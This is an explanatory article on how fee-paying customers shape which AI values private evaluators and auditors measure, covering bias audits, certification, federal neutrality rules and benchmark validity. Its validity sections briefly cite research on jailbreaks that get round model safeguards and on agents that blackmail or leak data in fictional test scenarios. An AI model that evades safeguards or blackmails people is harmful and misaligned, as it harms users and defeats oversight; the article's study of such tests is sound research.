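# How commercial incentives shape which AI values private evaluators measure

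## Private AI evaluators, who pays them, and what they mean by values

A private AI evaluator is a non-government organisation that tests, audits, rates or certifies AI systems, or the firms that build or use them. Accounting firms, small consultancies, software vendors, startups and non-profits all do this work. Customers hire them to find out, for example, whether a hiring tool treats women and men alike or whether a chatbot's advice is good for the person who takes it. Most of these evaluators depend on fees for their income, so what they measure depends partly on what customers will pay for.

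PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, made one such purchase in the spring of 2026, when it hired an auditor to check an automated tool it wanted to use on job applications. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using such tools in hiring unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. PwC hired the auditor without conceding that the law covered its tool. The auditor produced a table of ratios, which PwC (2026) published.

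An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Of 33,578 applications from women, 25,627 passed, a selection rate of 76.32%. The rate for men was 78.53%, so the impact ratio for women was 0.97. Asian applicants had the lowest ratio of the racial groups, 0.81, because 70.27% of them passed, compared with 86.22% of applicants of two or more races. The applications dated from June 2025 to April 2026, before PwC had deployed the tool.

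Fairness is a *construct*, something a test is meant to measure but nobody can observe directly. Its *operationalisation* is the procedure and formula that turn it into a number. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023), rather than PwC or its auditor, set the one used here in its rules for Local Law 144, including the racial categories, which it took from a form that employers file with the federal employment regulator. Another formula might measure whether the tool passes equally qualified people at equal rates. PwC's table cannot show this because the data behind it hold only sex, race and whether the application passed. Construct validity is the extent to which a figure such as 0.97 supports a claim about fairness.

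PwC bought an *audit*, an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria that ends in a finding. *Certification* adds a formal statement by an independent body that something meets specified requirements, as defined in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work. In February, PwC Canada (2026) began selling certification against ISO 42001, a standard for AI management systems. The certificate covers how an organisation governs its AI, so a certified company can still own an unfair model. ISO (2025) published the rules for certifiers as a separate standard. Even sellers use these terms inconsistently. PwC Canada's announcement also describes the service as "accreditation", which in the ISO/IEC vocabulary means vetting the certifiers.

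A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks or questions with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation startup Humane Intelligence PBC, insists that a benchmark is only a test. Fathom, an American group that promotes independent AI assurance, says in its industry survey *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that a real evaluation also requires defining the scope, choosing methods, and analysing and reporting the results.

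### Two meanings of "values"

PwC's advertising for its AI services lists fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and explainability (PwC, 2025). These are principles a system is supposed to respect, and an evaluator usually checks them by looking at what the system does, such as whom it rejects or whose data it exposes.

People also use "AI values" for the outlook that a model's answers express. A chatbot's answer about whether to leave a marriage, how to vote, or whether prayer helps will favor some view, even if the model has discriminated against nobody and leaked nothing. Private evaluators also sell or publish measures of outlook. Gloo, an American company that sells technology to churches, scores other companies' models on how far their answers support human flourishing, with faith as one of the dimensions. Somebody has to decide what a good answer looks like in order to score an outlook,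 and employment regulators don't supply a formula for that.

A chatbot could do well on values in one sense and badly in the other. For example, it could guard its users' privacy perfectly while nudging all of them towards one religion. But the two senses overlap, because choosing a formula for fairness already means taking a moral position. A member of the public in a British government focus group raised this difficulty when he said that bias comes down to a person's morals and asked, "How do you put that in AI and how do you measure that?"

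### The sellers

That focus group was part of *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), in which Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK. "Assurance" is the government's umbrella term for measuring and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. DSIT estimated that these firms employed about 12,500 people and generated £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is the value of what they sold minus the cost of the goods and services they bought to produce it.

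The £1.01 billion total overstates the size of the independent trade, because only 84 of the 524 firms specialise in assurance, and DSIT attributes £0.36 billion to them. Of the rest, 225 are AI developers, the largest group, 182 are diversified firms with other lines of business, and 33 are companies that adopted AI and do assurance in-house. The total also leaves out non-profits, because DSIT counted only commercial services. Even so, the number of specialists has grown quickly from the 17 that an earlier government study found in 2023.

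Ten months later, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) repeated the £1.01 billion figure but raised the forecast for 2035. DSIT had projected £6.53 billion if recent growth continued, while the roadmap projects over £18.8 billion if barriers to AI adoption fall. That would require roughly 30% growth a year for eleven years. The roadmap's stated purpose is to help the industry grow, and its forecast reads more like an ambition than a prediction. The government is less upbeat about the quality of the goods and services on sale, which it describes as "currently unclear".

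The large accounting firms are the best-known entrants. Kissin (2025), in *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products*, reported in the Financial Times that Deloitte, EY and PwC were all preparing AI assurance services, and compared the opportunity to the money auditors had made from checking companies' environmental and social reporting. EY's Pragasen Morgan was cautious because models change over time and the liability could be large, and he thought none of the big firms was ready to give complete assurance over an AI model. PwC launched its American service the day after the article appeared.

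PwC UK's (2025) formal independent assurance covers only a client's controls, meaning the procedures that surround an AI system. The same announcement lists testing whether the system itself is accurate or fair under PwC's existing advisory services. A client who buys the formal opinion may therefore not get a measurement of any value, such as fairness.

Specialist consultancies work closer to the system, though they don't always test it themselves. BABL AI, a small firm in Iowa City, audited a product that interviews job candidates by voice and scores the transcript. According to BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026), the vendor, Eightfold AI, ran the bias tests. BABL AI inspected documents, interviewed staff and sampled the data, then passed the testing on every section. Eightfold had too little real data on race, so language models played the candidates, in twelve personas such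 as "anxious" and "evasive", and only an invented name signalled a candidate's race. A test built that way can't detect whether the speech recognition mishears some accents more than others. BABL AI drew special attention to the synthetic data and expressly did not certify the product as "bias-free". Its pass is an opinion on Eightfold's testing, though a customer skimming the summary might think it covers more.

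Compliance software vendors sell tools for checking rather than the checks themselves. Vanta, for example, sells software that gathers the records a company must show an auditor. Other platforms let clients run and manage their own tests. Startups such as Chowdhury's Humane Intelligence build tests where none exist. One of her clients, in the car industry, worried that an AI navigation aid would distract drivers. No benchmark covered that, so her firm had to invent a test. She told Fathom that the client always helps decide what counts as success: "A hundred percent of the time, I am co-working to help define good." This may well be the only sensible way to test a product that has no standard, but it also means that the customer helps decide how values are measured.

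Gloo belongs to a smaller group of companies that rate AI models while selling AI of their own, and its ranking covers its competitors. Accounting firms and consultancies have a milder version of the problem, since many of them also sell fixes for the weaknesses they find. *Ensuring Trustworthy AI*, from Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a joint body of regulators, reports this practice among many of the providers it heard from, especially the larger ones. Both arrangements create a conflict of interest, in which a secondary interest such as income risks distorting an evaluator's judgment.

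Non-profits, by contrast, can examine a system that nobody asked them to examine. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, analysed a score that American courts used to predict reoffending and showed that it falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. The score's vendor, Northpointe, had not commissioned the work. Among other non-profits, Upturn does comparable studies, and METR tests what the newest models can do on their own.

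### First, second and third parties

Sellers like to describe their evaluations as "third-party", a term with at least two established meanings. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, classify evaluations by the evaluator's interest in what is being evaluated. A first-party evaluation comes from the product's provider, a second-party evaluation from someone with an interest in using the product, and a third-party evaluation from a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. An outside consultant under contract is still doing first-party work if the provider controls that work.

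*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a survey of people who audit algorithms, follows the usage common among academic researchers and classifies auditors by their relationship to the organization being audited. Internal teams are first parties, contractors are second parties, and only people with no contractual relationship to the organization are third parties.

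| Who evaluates | ISO/IEC | Costanza-Chock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | First party | First party |
| A consultant under the developer's control | First party | Second party |
| A customer checking a product before buying | Second party | No clear place |
| An independent firm that the developer pays | Third party | Second party |
| A journalist or academic with no contract | Third party | Third party |

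The money is concentrated in the fourth row, where disputes over the term "third-party" also begin. The hiring-software company pymetrics paid two academics to audit its product and marketed the result as a peer-reviewed third-party audit. Many researchers objected in an open letter because pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Practitioners also define the term in other ways. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a cybersecurity and compliance firm, calls audit firms the second party and reserves "third party" for the bodies that accredit them. Even Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe New York's hiring audits as third-party, although the auditors there generally work under contract. Buyers therefore learn little from the label "third-party" unless they also know who paid for the report.

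### Who pays, and for what

Often the evaluated firm pays. Eightfold was BABL AI's client, and the report includes a declaration that the fees had no bearing on the decision. An arrangement in which a firm chooses and pays its own evaluator is called *evaluated-party-pays*, or issuer-pays in credit rating. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside audits of the leading AI developers, has an appendix on the risks of this arrangement and the alternatives. Firms that pay for their own evaluation mostly want a result they can show to others. DSIT found that most users of assurance buy it to limit risks to their reputation, and PwC tells prospective clients that they gain a competitive edge by demonstrating that their AI is responsible.

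A firm that deploys somebody else's system has more reason to want an informative evaluation, because it will bear the consequences if the system fails in its own setting. Chowdhury gives the example of an insurer whose AI agent judges whether a customer's appeal is valid. No off-the-shelf benchmark covers that agent, and if it judges wrongly, the insurer faces angry customers and possibly a lawsuit. Deployers also buy evaluations for show. PwC's bias audit was partly a legal precaution, for a law that PwC did not admit applied. Legislators can create this sort of demand with a single law. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires independent audits of the largest online platforms. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) studied that act alongside Britain's Online Safety Act. They warn that traditional auditors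 may standardise the work so heavily that the more ambitious methods from research are abandoned.

Insurers and investors want a forecast of losses. Kissin noted that some insurers had begun to cover damage from malfunctioning AI tools such as customer service chatbots. An insurer that writes such a policy needs to know how often the chatbot fails and how much each failure costs. An investor wants similar information about a company's future liabilities. Neither has an obvious reason to pay for evidence of a harm that will never cost the company money.

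Governments pay for evaluation methods as well as evaluations. The UK government set up an £11 million fund for new assurance techniques aimed at the risks of highly capable AI systems, with a first round of applications due in spring 2026. The government wants to understand those risks, but it also wants more firms to adopt AI and a bigger assurance industry, and its roadmap presents these aims as one programme.

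Foundations can pay for work that has no customer. *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, from Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil-society groups, asks funders to support evaluators in non-profit and public-interest settings. AI developers also offer outside researchers free credits to run tests on their models, which, like a grant, can save an evaluator a good deal of money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts a philanthropic grant as a resource under the evaluator's control for as long as the funding runs, but counts a provider's credits only in part, because the provider can take them back.

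## Why some values find a paying customer and others do not

Evaluators who live on fees tend to leave unmeasured whatever their customers don't ask about. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A private evaluator measures what someone will pay for.
2. Most of those who pay are firms trying to limit their legal and reputational exposure, meaning what they could lose to a lawsuit, a fine or a scandal.
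3. That exposure covers only some values.
4. So the values that evaluators measure are a biased sample of the values that matter.

"Biased" has its statistical sense here. A company's good scores on a few values would be some evidence about the rest if evaluators had picked those few at random. But they are little evidence when evaluators pick the values a company could be sued over, because the company had a special reason to work on those.

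The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises. Lawsuits and scandals often come after serious harm, so the values that create exposure might also be the ones that matter most. The argument works only if they aren't, which is hard to test because there is no agreed list of the values that matter.

The first premise is almost self-evident for a firm that depends on fees. Non-profits such as ProPublica are an exception because they can run tests that no customer ordered. Fee-earning evaluators also have some influence over what their customers want, because they often have to explain what a vague regulation requires. The second and third premises concern how companies behave, and researchers have gathered evidence on both.

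### What clients ask auditors to do

*The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, December 2024) is based on interviews with 34 people who review how organisations govern or use AI. The 34, out of 100 contacted, came from 23 organisations in seven countries. Eighteen of the organisations audited other firms. The other five, which included banks and an insurer, employed auditors to check their own systems. Almost all the work was for the private sector.

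Regulation came up in 104 of the 324 interview quotes about why companies want an audit, and reputation in 69, making them the two most common motives. An auditor in Britain said that regulation determines which priorities companies act on, because "there are only so many priorities they can pursue". The law that interviewees mentioned most was the European Union's AI Act, which companies were paying to prepare for while it was still a proposal.

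These counts support the second premise, though less firmly than its wording suggests. At least 151 of the quotes, nearly half, mentioned neither regulation nor reputation. Some clients acted from conviction or because a senior leader cared, and others wanted a system that worked. An auditor in Singapore said that companies which start out afraid of the press soon realise that "if our models are not good enough, we don't want to use them". Counting quotes also gives extra weight to talkative interviewees, and most of them were describing the motives of the people who paid them.

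The auditors concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability (how well people can find out why a system produced a given result). They tested fairness most often, especially by comparing outcomes between groups, as in PwC's table. The software sellers in the sample mostly built tools for the same three values. Clients' legal worries also shaped how far each test went, since the checks they asked for often followed the wording of a regulation.

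Auditors spent most of their time with data scientists and with risk and compliance staff. Only a few sought out members of the public, such as the people a system might harm. When a fairer model was less accurate, the auditors let the client choose the threshold or the model. Nearly all the reports stayed inside the client's organisation. Schiff and colleagues also asked how auditors judged an audit's success. Many had no specific measure, and some said they had never thought about it explicitly.

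All of this describes the trade between April and August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and before New York City had written the rules for its hiring audits. The motives seem to have lasted. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) conducted ten interviews in September 2025 with people from commercial and non-profit AI developers. One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews is a small number, and that interviewee was talking about developers' own testing. But developers also buy outside evaluation, and they have little reason to decide differently when they do.

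### Which values create exposure

Companies worry a good deal about toxic output, meaning abusive or hateful text. One person told Reuel and colleagues that businesses focus on toxicity because it is already part of their corporate risk models, whereas bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to reputation. This makes sense because a single screenshot of a chatbot using a slur can embarrass a company, but somebody has to run a comparison to find out that the chatbot gives slightly worse answers to speakers of some languages.

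Exposure also changes with politics. A commercial developer told Reuel and colleagues that bias was not a priority and that "given the current political climate" it was something the company downplayed. Another said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies would rather report nothing than look bad. The reports developers publish with new models fit this account. Reuel and colleagues graded the detail in these reports from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (a full account of results and methods). The average grade for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the same quarter of 2025. Electricity use did not become harder to measure over that period, so measurement difficulty does not explain the drop, though the two averages cover only four and eleven models, respectively.

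The law also focuses on some settings more than others. New York's audits cover hiring, and the EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on listed uses such as education and employment. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for bias in everyday life more broadly. They took activities from an American time-use survey and had a language model write a small dilemma about each one. The model then played twenty characters from each of several groups, divided by race, gender or politics, and each character chose between two actions. The researchers measured bias as the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of choosing an action. They found statistically significant gaps in 506 dilemmas, spread across all seventeen of the survey's categories.

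The researchers rewrote dilemmas that showed no gap, up to three times, so the total of 506 doesn't measure how common such bias is. Then 500 American adults compared pairs of cases and chose which one more deserved a review. They favoured cases that were relevant to many people or had high stakes, and the area of life mattered less. One participant wanted scrutiny of a dilemma about a fishing tournament, which no bias law is likely to cover, because the model had made Native American characters look less sociable than Hispanic or Latino ones.

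This is the closest thing to an independent list of what matters, and it only partly supports the conclusion. Participants ranked a case about a job interview first, so on that point they agreed with New York's legislators. They also tended not to object to stereotypes that matched what they already believed. When female characters were quicker than male ones to set off a siren at the sight of a stranger, one participant objected to the portrayal and another found it realistic.

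### Cheap, comparable and fixable

Exposure explains what clients will pay for. Sellers have preferences too, and some values make better products than others.

The most obvious reason is that some values cost less to measure than others. A program that classifies text as toxic or harmless can score thousands of a chatbot's answers without anybody reading them, and running it for each additional client costs very little. Reuel and colleagues note that such programs often flag too much or too little, and that human reviewers work slowly and can find the material distressing. To learn how a developer treats the workers who label its training data, an evaluator would have to ask those workers, then repeat the process for the next developer.

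A seller also does better with a score that means the same thing for every customer. Anyone with selection rates can calculate an impact ratio, so a vendor can sell the same dashboard to a bank and a supermarket. Neither has any use for Rumman Chowdhury's test of whether a navigation aid distracts drivers. But the scores are often less comparable than they look. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, pointed out that there were countless bias tests and that it was unclear which suited which system, or whether a pass mark should be 50%, 80% or 81%. They also expected the bodies that train and certify AI auditors to compete on price and speed, which would lower quality. Elaborate tests that need highly trained people would presumably suffer most.

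Auditors can also make money by fixing the problems they find. An American auditor described the pleasure of telling a client that removing twenty input variables and adjusting some settings had left its model with far less disparity between groups. Several of the auditors whom Schiff and colleagues interviewed built improved models for clients, and external auditors hoped that one engagement would lead to another. Selling the remedy along with the audit is a conflict of interest, and it also affects which problems auditors look for. An auditor can charge to reduce disparity in a scoring model, but has no remedy to sell after concluding that a company shouldn't score people by machine at all.

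An in-house auditor at a Canadian company once planned to define fairness, measure it, and classify systems as fair or unfair. "After I did some reading, I abandoned this idea," he said. A vendor selling a fairness dashboard would lose more money by reaching the same conclusion.

### How a buyer's rule creates demand

Demand for a measurement can appear quickly when a big customer changes its terms. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, told federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars models from slanting their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from deliberately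 building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

This is a value in the second sense described earlier, the outlook that a model's answers express. The order gave vendors a financial reason to comply. Contracts must require compliance, and if a vendor breaks the terms, fails to fix the problem within a reasonable time and loses the contract, it must pay the cost of removing its model.

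Russell Vought, the director of the White House's budget office, sent agencies the detailed instructions in December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to rewrite their purchasing policies. They must ask every vendor for an acceptable-use policy, the standard documents describing the model, guidance for users, and a channel for complaints. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests. In Vought's example of such a test, the tester uses pairs of prompts to make the same request about two opposing political sides and compares the answers. The order itself describes a similar failure involving race, in which a model would not make images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other groups.

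The memo lets each agency decide whether to ask for bias tests, although the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that vendors now had to measure and disclose their models' political bias. The memo also doesn't require anyone to hire an outside evaluator. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, criticised this in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), noting that the budget office's earlier guidance on buying AI did call for independent evaluation. She worried more that vendors with existing contracts would escape scrutiny. Her example was Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which agencies kept using after a coalition that included her group sent the budget office examples of Grok's bias. Vendors have less reason to pay for tests if they doubt that anyone will enforce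 the rule.

Other parts of the government have since turned the memo into purchasing terms. The Department of Energy (2026) sent its buyers a letter on the two principles in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages contracts used across the government, went further and drafted a standard clause. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) compared two drafts in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The March draft would require contractors to make "commercial efforts" to keep their AI unbiased, while the June draft would require them to ensure it. Both would let the government run unannounced tests with benchmarks that it would reveal only if it penalised a contractor for bias. Because vendors could not see the benchmarks in advance, they would have a good reason to buy practice tests.

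Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still objected to the GSA's revised AI clause, including its bias terms (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). In October, the GSA issued a version without waiting for formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). That version included changes some industry groups had asked for and was set to take effect on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

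The evidence that private evaluators have responded is thin. Fiddler AI, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, published a guide for agencies called *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI*. The guide stresses that the requirements are enforceable, and its subtitle advertises "ongoing AI oversight," which is roughly what the company sells. The memo gives such firms an opportunity, because it lists tools for comparing models' outputs among the features an agency may ask about. But a guide costs much less to produce than a test of political slant. So far the rule has given vendors a reason to measure neutrality while letting them do it themselves.

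Anyone who built such a test would struggle to define what it should detect. The law firm Baker Botts observed that the March draft had no standard for separating ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. The official wording has also changed. The order names DEI as a dogma, but Vought's summary of the same principle omits it. The GSA restored the reference to DEI in March and removed it again in June.

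### Would evaluators without customers choose differently?

Academic researchers don't have clients, but they also leave some values unmeasured. If private evaluators neglect the same values, the reason may be that those values are hard to measure, and the case for a commercial explanation is much weaker.

Reuel and colleagues collected evidence that can test this. They examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, mostly peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards by outsiders. They sorted the contents into seven kinds of social impact.

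| Social impact | Share of developers' release reports covering it | Outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or culturally sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 35% | 386 |
| Financial cost | 46% | 164 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Environmental cost | 41% | 154 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 8% | 0 |

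The right-hand column counts each model separately, so a leaderboard covering many models adds many evaluations. The developers' figures for the two kinds of cost are generous because a report earned some credit just for naming the chips used in training.

Even so, the objection has good support. Outside evaluators had no client to please, yet half of their evaluations concerned sensitive content and none dealt with working conditions. One interviewee thought sensitive content was easier to define and measure than the other categories. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps in privacy and labour to a lack of reliable methods.

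They explain the environmental gap differently. Developers used to report their environmental impact and then stopped, so they knew how to measure it but were no longer willing to report it. Labour practices are also hard to measure, partly because companies prefer to keep the information to themselves. An outsider can't count a developer's data labellers, or find out what they earn, unless the developer discloses it. Energy use is hard to measure for the same reason, and one interviewee complained that some computing providers "will not tell you the zip code of their data center".

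The example of privacy suggests that people will attempt a difficult measurement when somebody pays for it, so difficulty alone may not explain which values get measured. Outside researchers seldom tested privacy, but it was one of the three values that commercial auditors routinely checked in 2022, probably because data-protection law puts companies at legal risk. The comparison is loose, because checking how a company's system handles personal data differs from testing whether a language model leaks its training data.

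Academics aren't free of financial influence either, because they need computing power and access to models, and whoever supplies these can influence what gets tested. In the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied, local researchers often contributed data, languages and test questions while institutions elsewhere kept control of the infrastructure and the framework. Teams that designed their own evaluation without controlling the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. Academics also like cheap automated scoring, for the same reasons that vendors do. Comparing paid evaluation with unpaid research is therefore a poor way to isolate the effect of payment.

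On this evidence, the difficulty of measuring a value probably explains more than money does about why some values aren't measured at all. Money better explains why developers drop a measurement they already know how to make. The study by Reuel and colleagues can't settle this for the broadest values, because it left out effects on trust, inequality and the concentration of authority on the grounds that they depend on how people use a model. It also graded how fully a source reported its tests, without judging the quality of the tests. Outside evaluations averaged 2.64 out of 3 and developers' reports 0.77, but part of that difference comes from the scoring method, which gave a developer's report zero for every topic it skipped and counted an outside paper only for the topics it covered.

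### Values that legislators chose

The second objection is that nothing is wrong with the law deciding much of what evaluators measure. New York's city council voted for the hiring audits, and the European Parliament voted for the AI Act. If elected representatives decide that discrimination in hiring needs checking first, an evaluator who measures what clients will pay for is also following that decision, and it is unfair to call the result of a democratic choice a "biased sample".

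This answer works well for demand that comes from legislation. It doesn't cover reputation, the second most common motive in 2022, because nobody voted on which failures should embarrass a company. It only partly covers the federal rules on neutral AI. Voters elected the president who signed the order, but Congress did not pass it, a successor could revoke it, and Vought's memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Legislators also haven't necessarily considered and rejected the values they leave out of a law, so a law about hiring doesn't mean they decided that bias in medical advice is acceptable.

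Legislators also tend to name a value and leave others to work out how to measure it. The auditors whom Schiff and colleagues interviewed complained that they couldn't answer when clients asked what the rules required. One American auditor said the honest answer was "I don't know, regulators don't know." The auditors still had to choose an interpretation, and the client then chose the threshold.

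## What it takes for a test to measure the value it names

An auditor measuring a value like "fairness" must decide what the word means and then how to count it, and can get either decision wrong. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrowed a scheme from the social sciences that separates these decisions. A tester starts with everything people might mean by the word, narrows that to an explicit definition, builds an instrument that fits it, and then takes measurements.

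Wallach and colleagues' main example is a test of how much a chatbot demeans social groups. The tester might choose women, people over 40 and disabled people as the groups, and define demeaning text by patterns such as comparing a group to animals or a disease. The instrument would include the people who read the chatbot's answers, their instructions, and a rule for adding up what they find. A critic could then object to the definition because the patterns leave out slurs, or to the instrument because the readers missed half the insults. Wallach and colleagues want testers to write the definition down because people without technical training can argue about a definition much more easily than about scoring code.

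### Validity, reliability, accuracy and usefulness

Construct validity is how well a score supports a claim, so it depends on the claim as well as the test. A quiz on school arithmetic may be good evidence that a model can do school arithmetic but poor evidence that it can reason. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied the idea to computer systems that score people. They stress that validity is a matter of degree, so a tester has to argue for it and can't treat it as a yes-or-no check.

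A test is *reliable* if it gives similar results when repeated on something that hasn't changed. Many American school districts score teachers with a model based on changes in their pupils' test results. Jacobs and Wallach cite Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience, who got 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have improved that much, so the score was probably unreliable, and an unreliable score can hardly be valid.

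But a reliable test isn't necessarily valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while leaving out much of what it is meant to measure. Anyone who recalculates PwC's impact ratio for women will get 0.97 again, whether or not 0.97 means fairness. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) explains why it helps to know whether a test lacks validity or reliability. A bias test with poor validity might still work for another kind of bias, while an unreliable test may be based on sound theory and only need a better implementation.

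*Accuracy* in AI usually means the share of a model's answers that match an answer key. A model can be 95% accurate on a moral quiz whose answer key only records its writers' opinions, which is a worry for a benchmark of human flourishing.

*Usefulness* is whether a score helps somebody make a decision. A valid test can be useless for choosing between models if they all do about equally well on it. A filter that mostly catches swear words is not a valid test for abuse, but it may still be useful to a company that mainly wants to avoid embarrassing screenshots.

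### Kinds of validity

Jacobs and Wallach describe seven kinds of validity, of which five matter most here. (The other two concern whether scores look plausible and whether they support interesting hypotheses.)

A test has *content validity* if it covers the whole construct and nothing else. COMPAS, the reoffending score that ProPublica analysed, fell short on both counts because its makers defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. That definition misses crimes that never lead to an arrest and counts false arrests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the standard names for these faults, "construct underrepresentation" and "construct-irrelevant variance". A test also has the second fault if, for example, it gives an answer a high mark for being long and fluent.

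Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 tested only for predefined, known risks. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, so most of the others count a trivial failure as much as a grave one.

*Convergent validity* means that a test agrees with other measures of the same construct. Sarah Wysocki, another teacher in Jacobs and Wallach's account, got a low score from a model of this type despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. Agreement is reassuring only if the other measure is sound. A rival to COMPAS that also relied on arrests would probably agree with it and share its flaw. Ratings of corporate responsibility are well known for disagreeing with each other.

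To check whether two tests of language models agree, researchers usually use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and -1 if one order is the reverse of the other. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied it to tests of AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. One of these tests, AgentHarm, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes. After the researchers adjusted for general knowledge, its scores correlated at 0.72 with those from a separate test of whether jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) work. With only 19 models, the plausible range ran from 0.17 to 0.97, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

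A test has *discriminant validity* if it doesn't track some other construct more closely than it should. American health systems have used models to find the patients who most need extra care, using the cost of care as a stand-in for need. Black patients often had less access to care and therefore cost less than equally sick white patients, so the models were partly measuring access. In one such model, only 18% of the patients picked for extra help were Black.

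*Predictive validity* is how well scores predict something outside the test that should be related to the construct. The health model did badly on this as well, since Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. Wang and colleagues tried a similar check with R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of agents' actions and decides whether they were unsafe. They tested whether models that scored higher on R-Judge were also better at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The estimated correlation was 0.41 across 18 models, but only 0.23 across 25.

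*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the score. Some schools manipulated their teacher scores, teachers taught to the test, and districts fired people with low scores. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) adds that the way people measure a construct changes how they understand it, so a company that often sees one fairness ratio may come to equate it with fairness. This kind of validity fits less neatly with the others, because people can misuse a good measure.

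### How often benchmark papers supply the evidence

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how often benchmark developers offer this kind of evidence. The researchers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. The language model GPT-4o mini cut these to 522, and human reviewers then cut them to 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark of what language models can do. Twenty-nine experts answered 21 questions about each paper, covering its construct, tasks, scoring and claims.

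Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about two in five papers had a widely accepted definition. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a model's small lead is luck. Just over half (53.4%) gave some evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

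Choosing questions for convenience is one reason some benchmarks fail to measure what they name. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses a no-calculator mathematics exam. The examiners will have picked numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score won't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

These percentages are approximate. Reviewers coded 46 papers twice, and their agreement averaged a mediocre 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also measures only what authors wrote, and a benchmark can be valid even if its paper doesn't argue for its validity. Above all, the review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, where commercial pressure would be easiest to see. It is therefore weak evidence about private evaluators, though it suggests that people can neglect validity even without a commercial motive.

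### Safety tests that track capability

In 2024, a group led by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, looked for failures of discriminant validity in tests of AI safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, took 26 chat models and twelve benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics problems and medical exam questions. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the weighted sum on which the models differed most:

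capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's rescaled score on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. The resulting capability score captured 70.8% of the variation in the twelve sets of scores. The researchers then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, scoring all the safety benchmarks so that higher meant safer.

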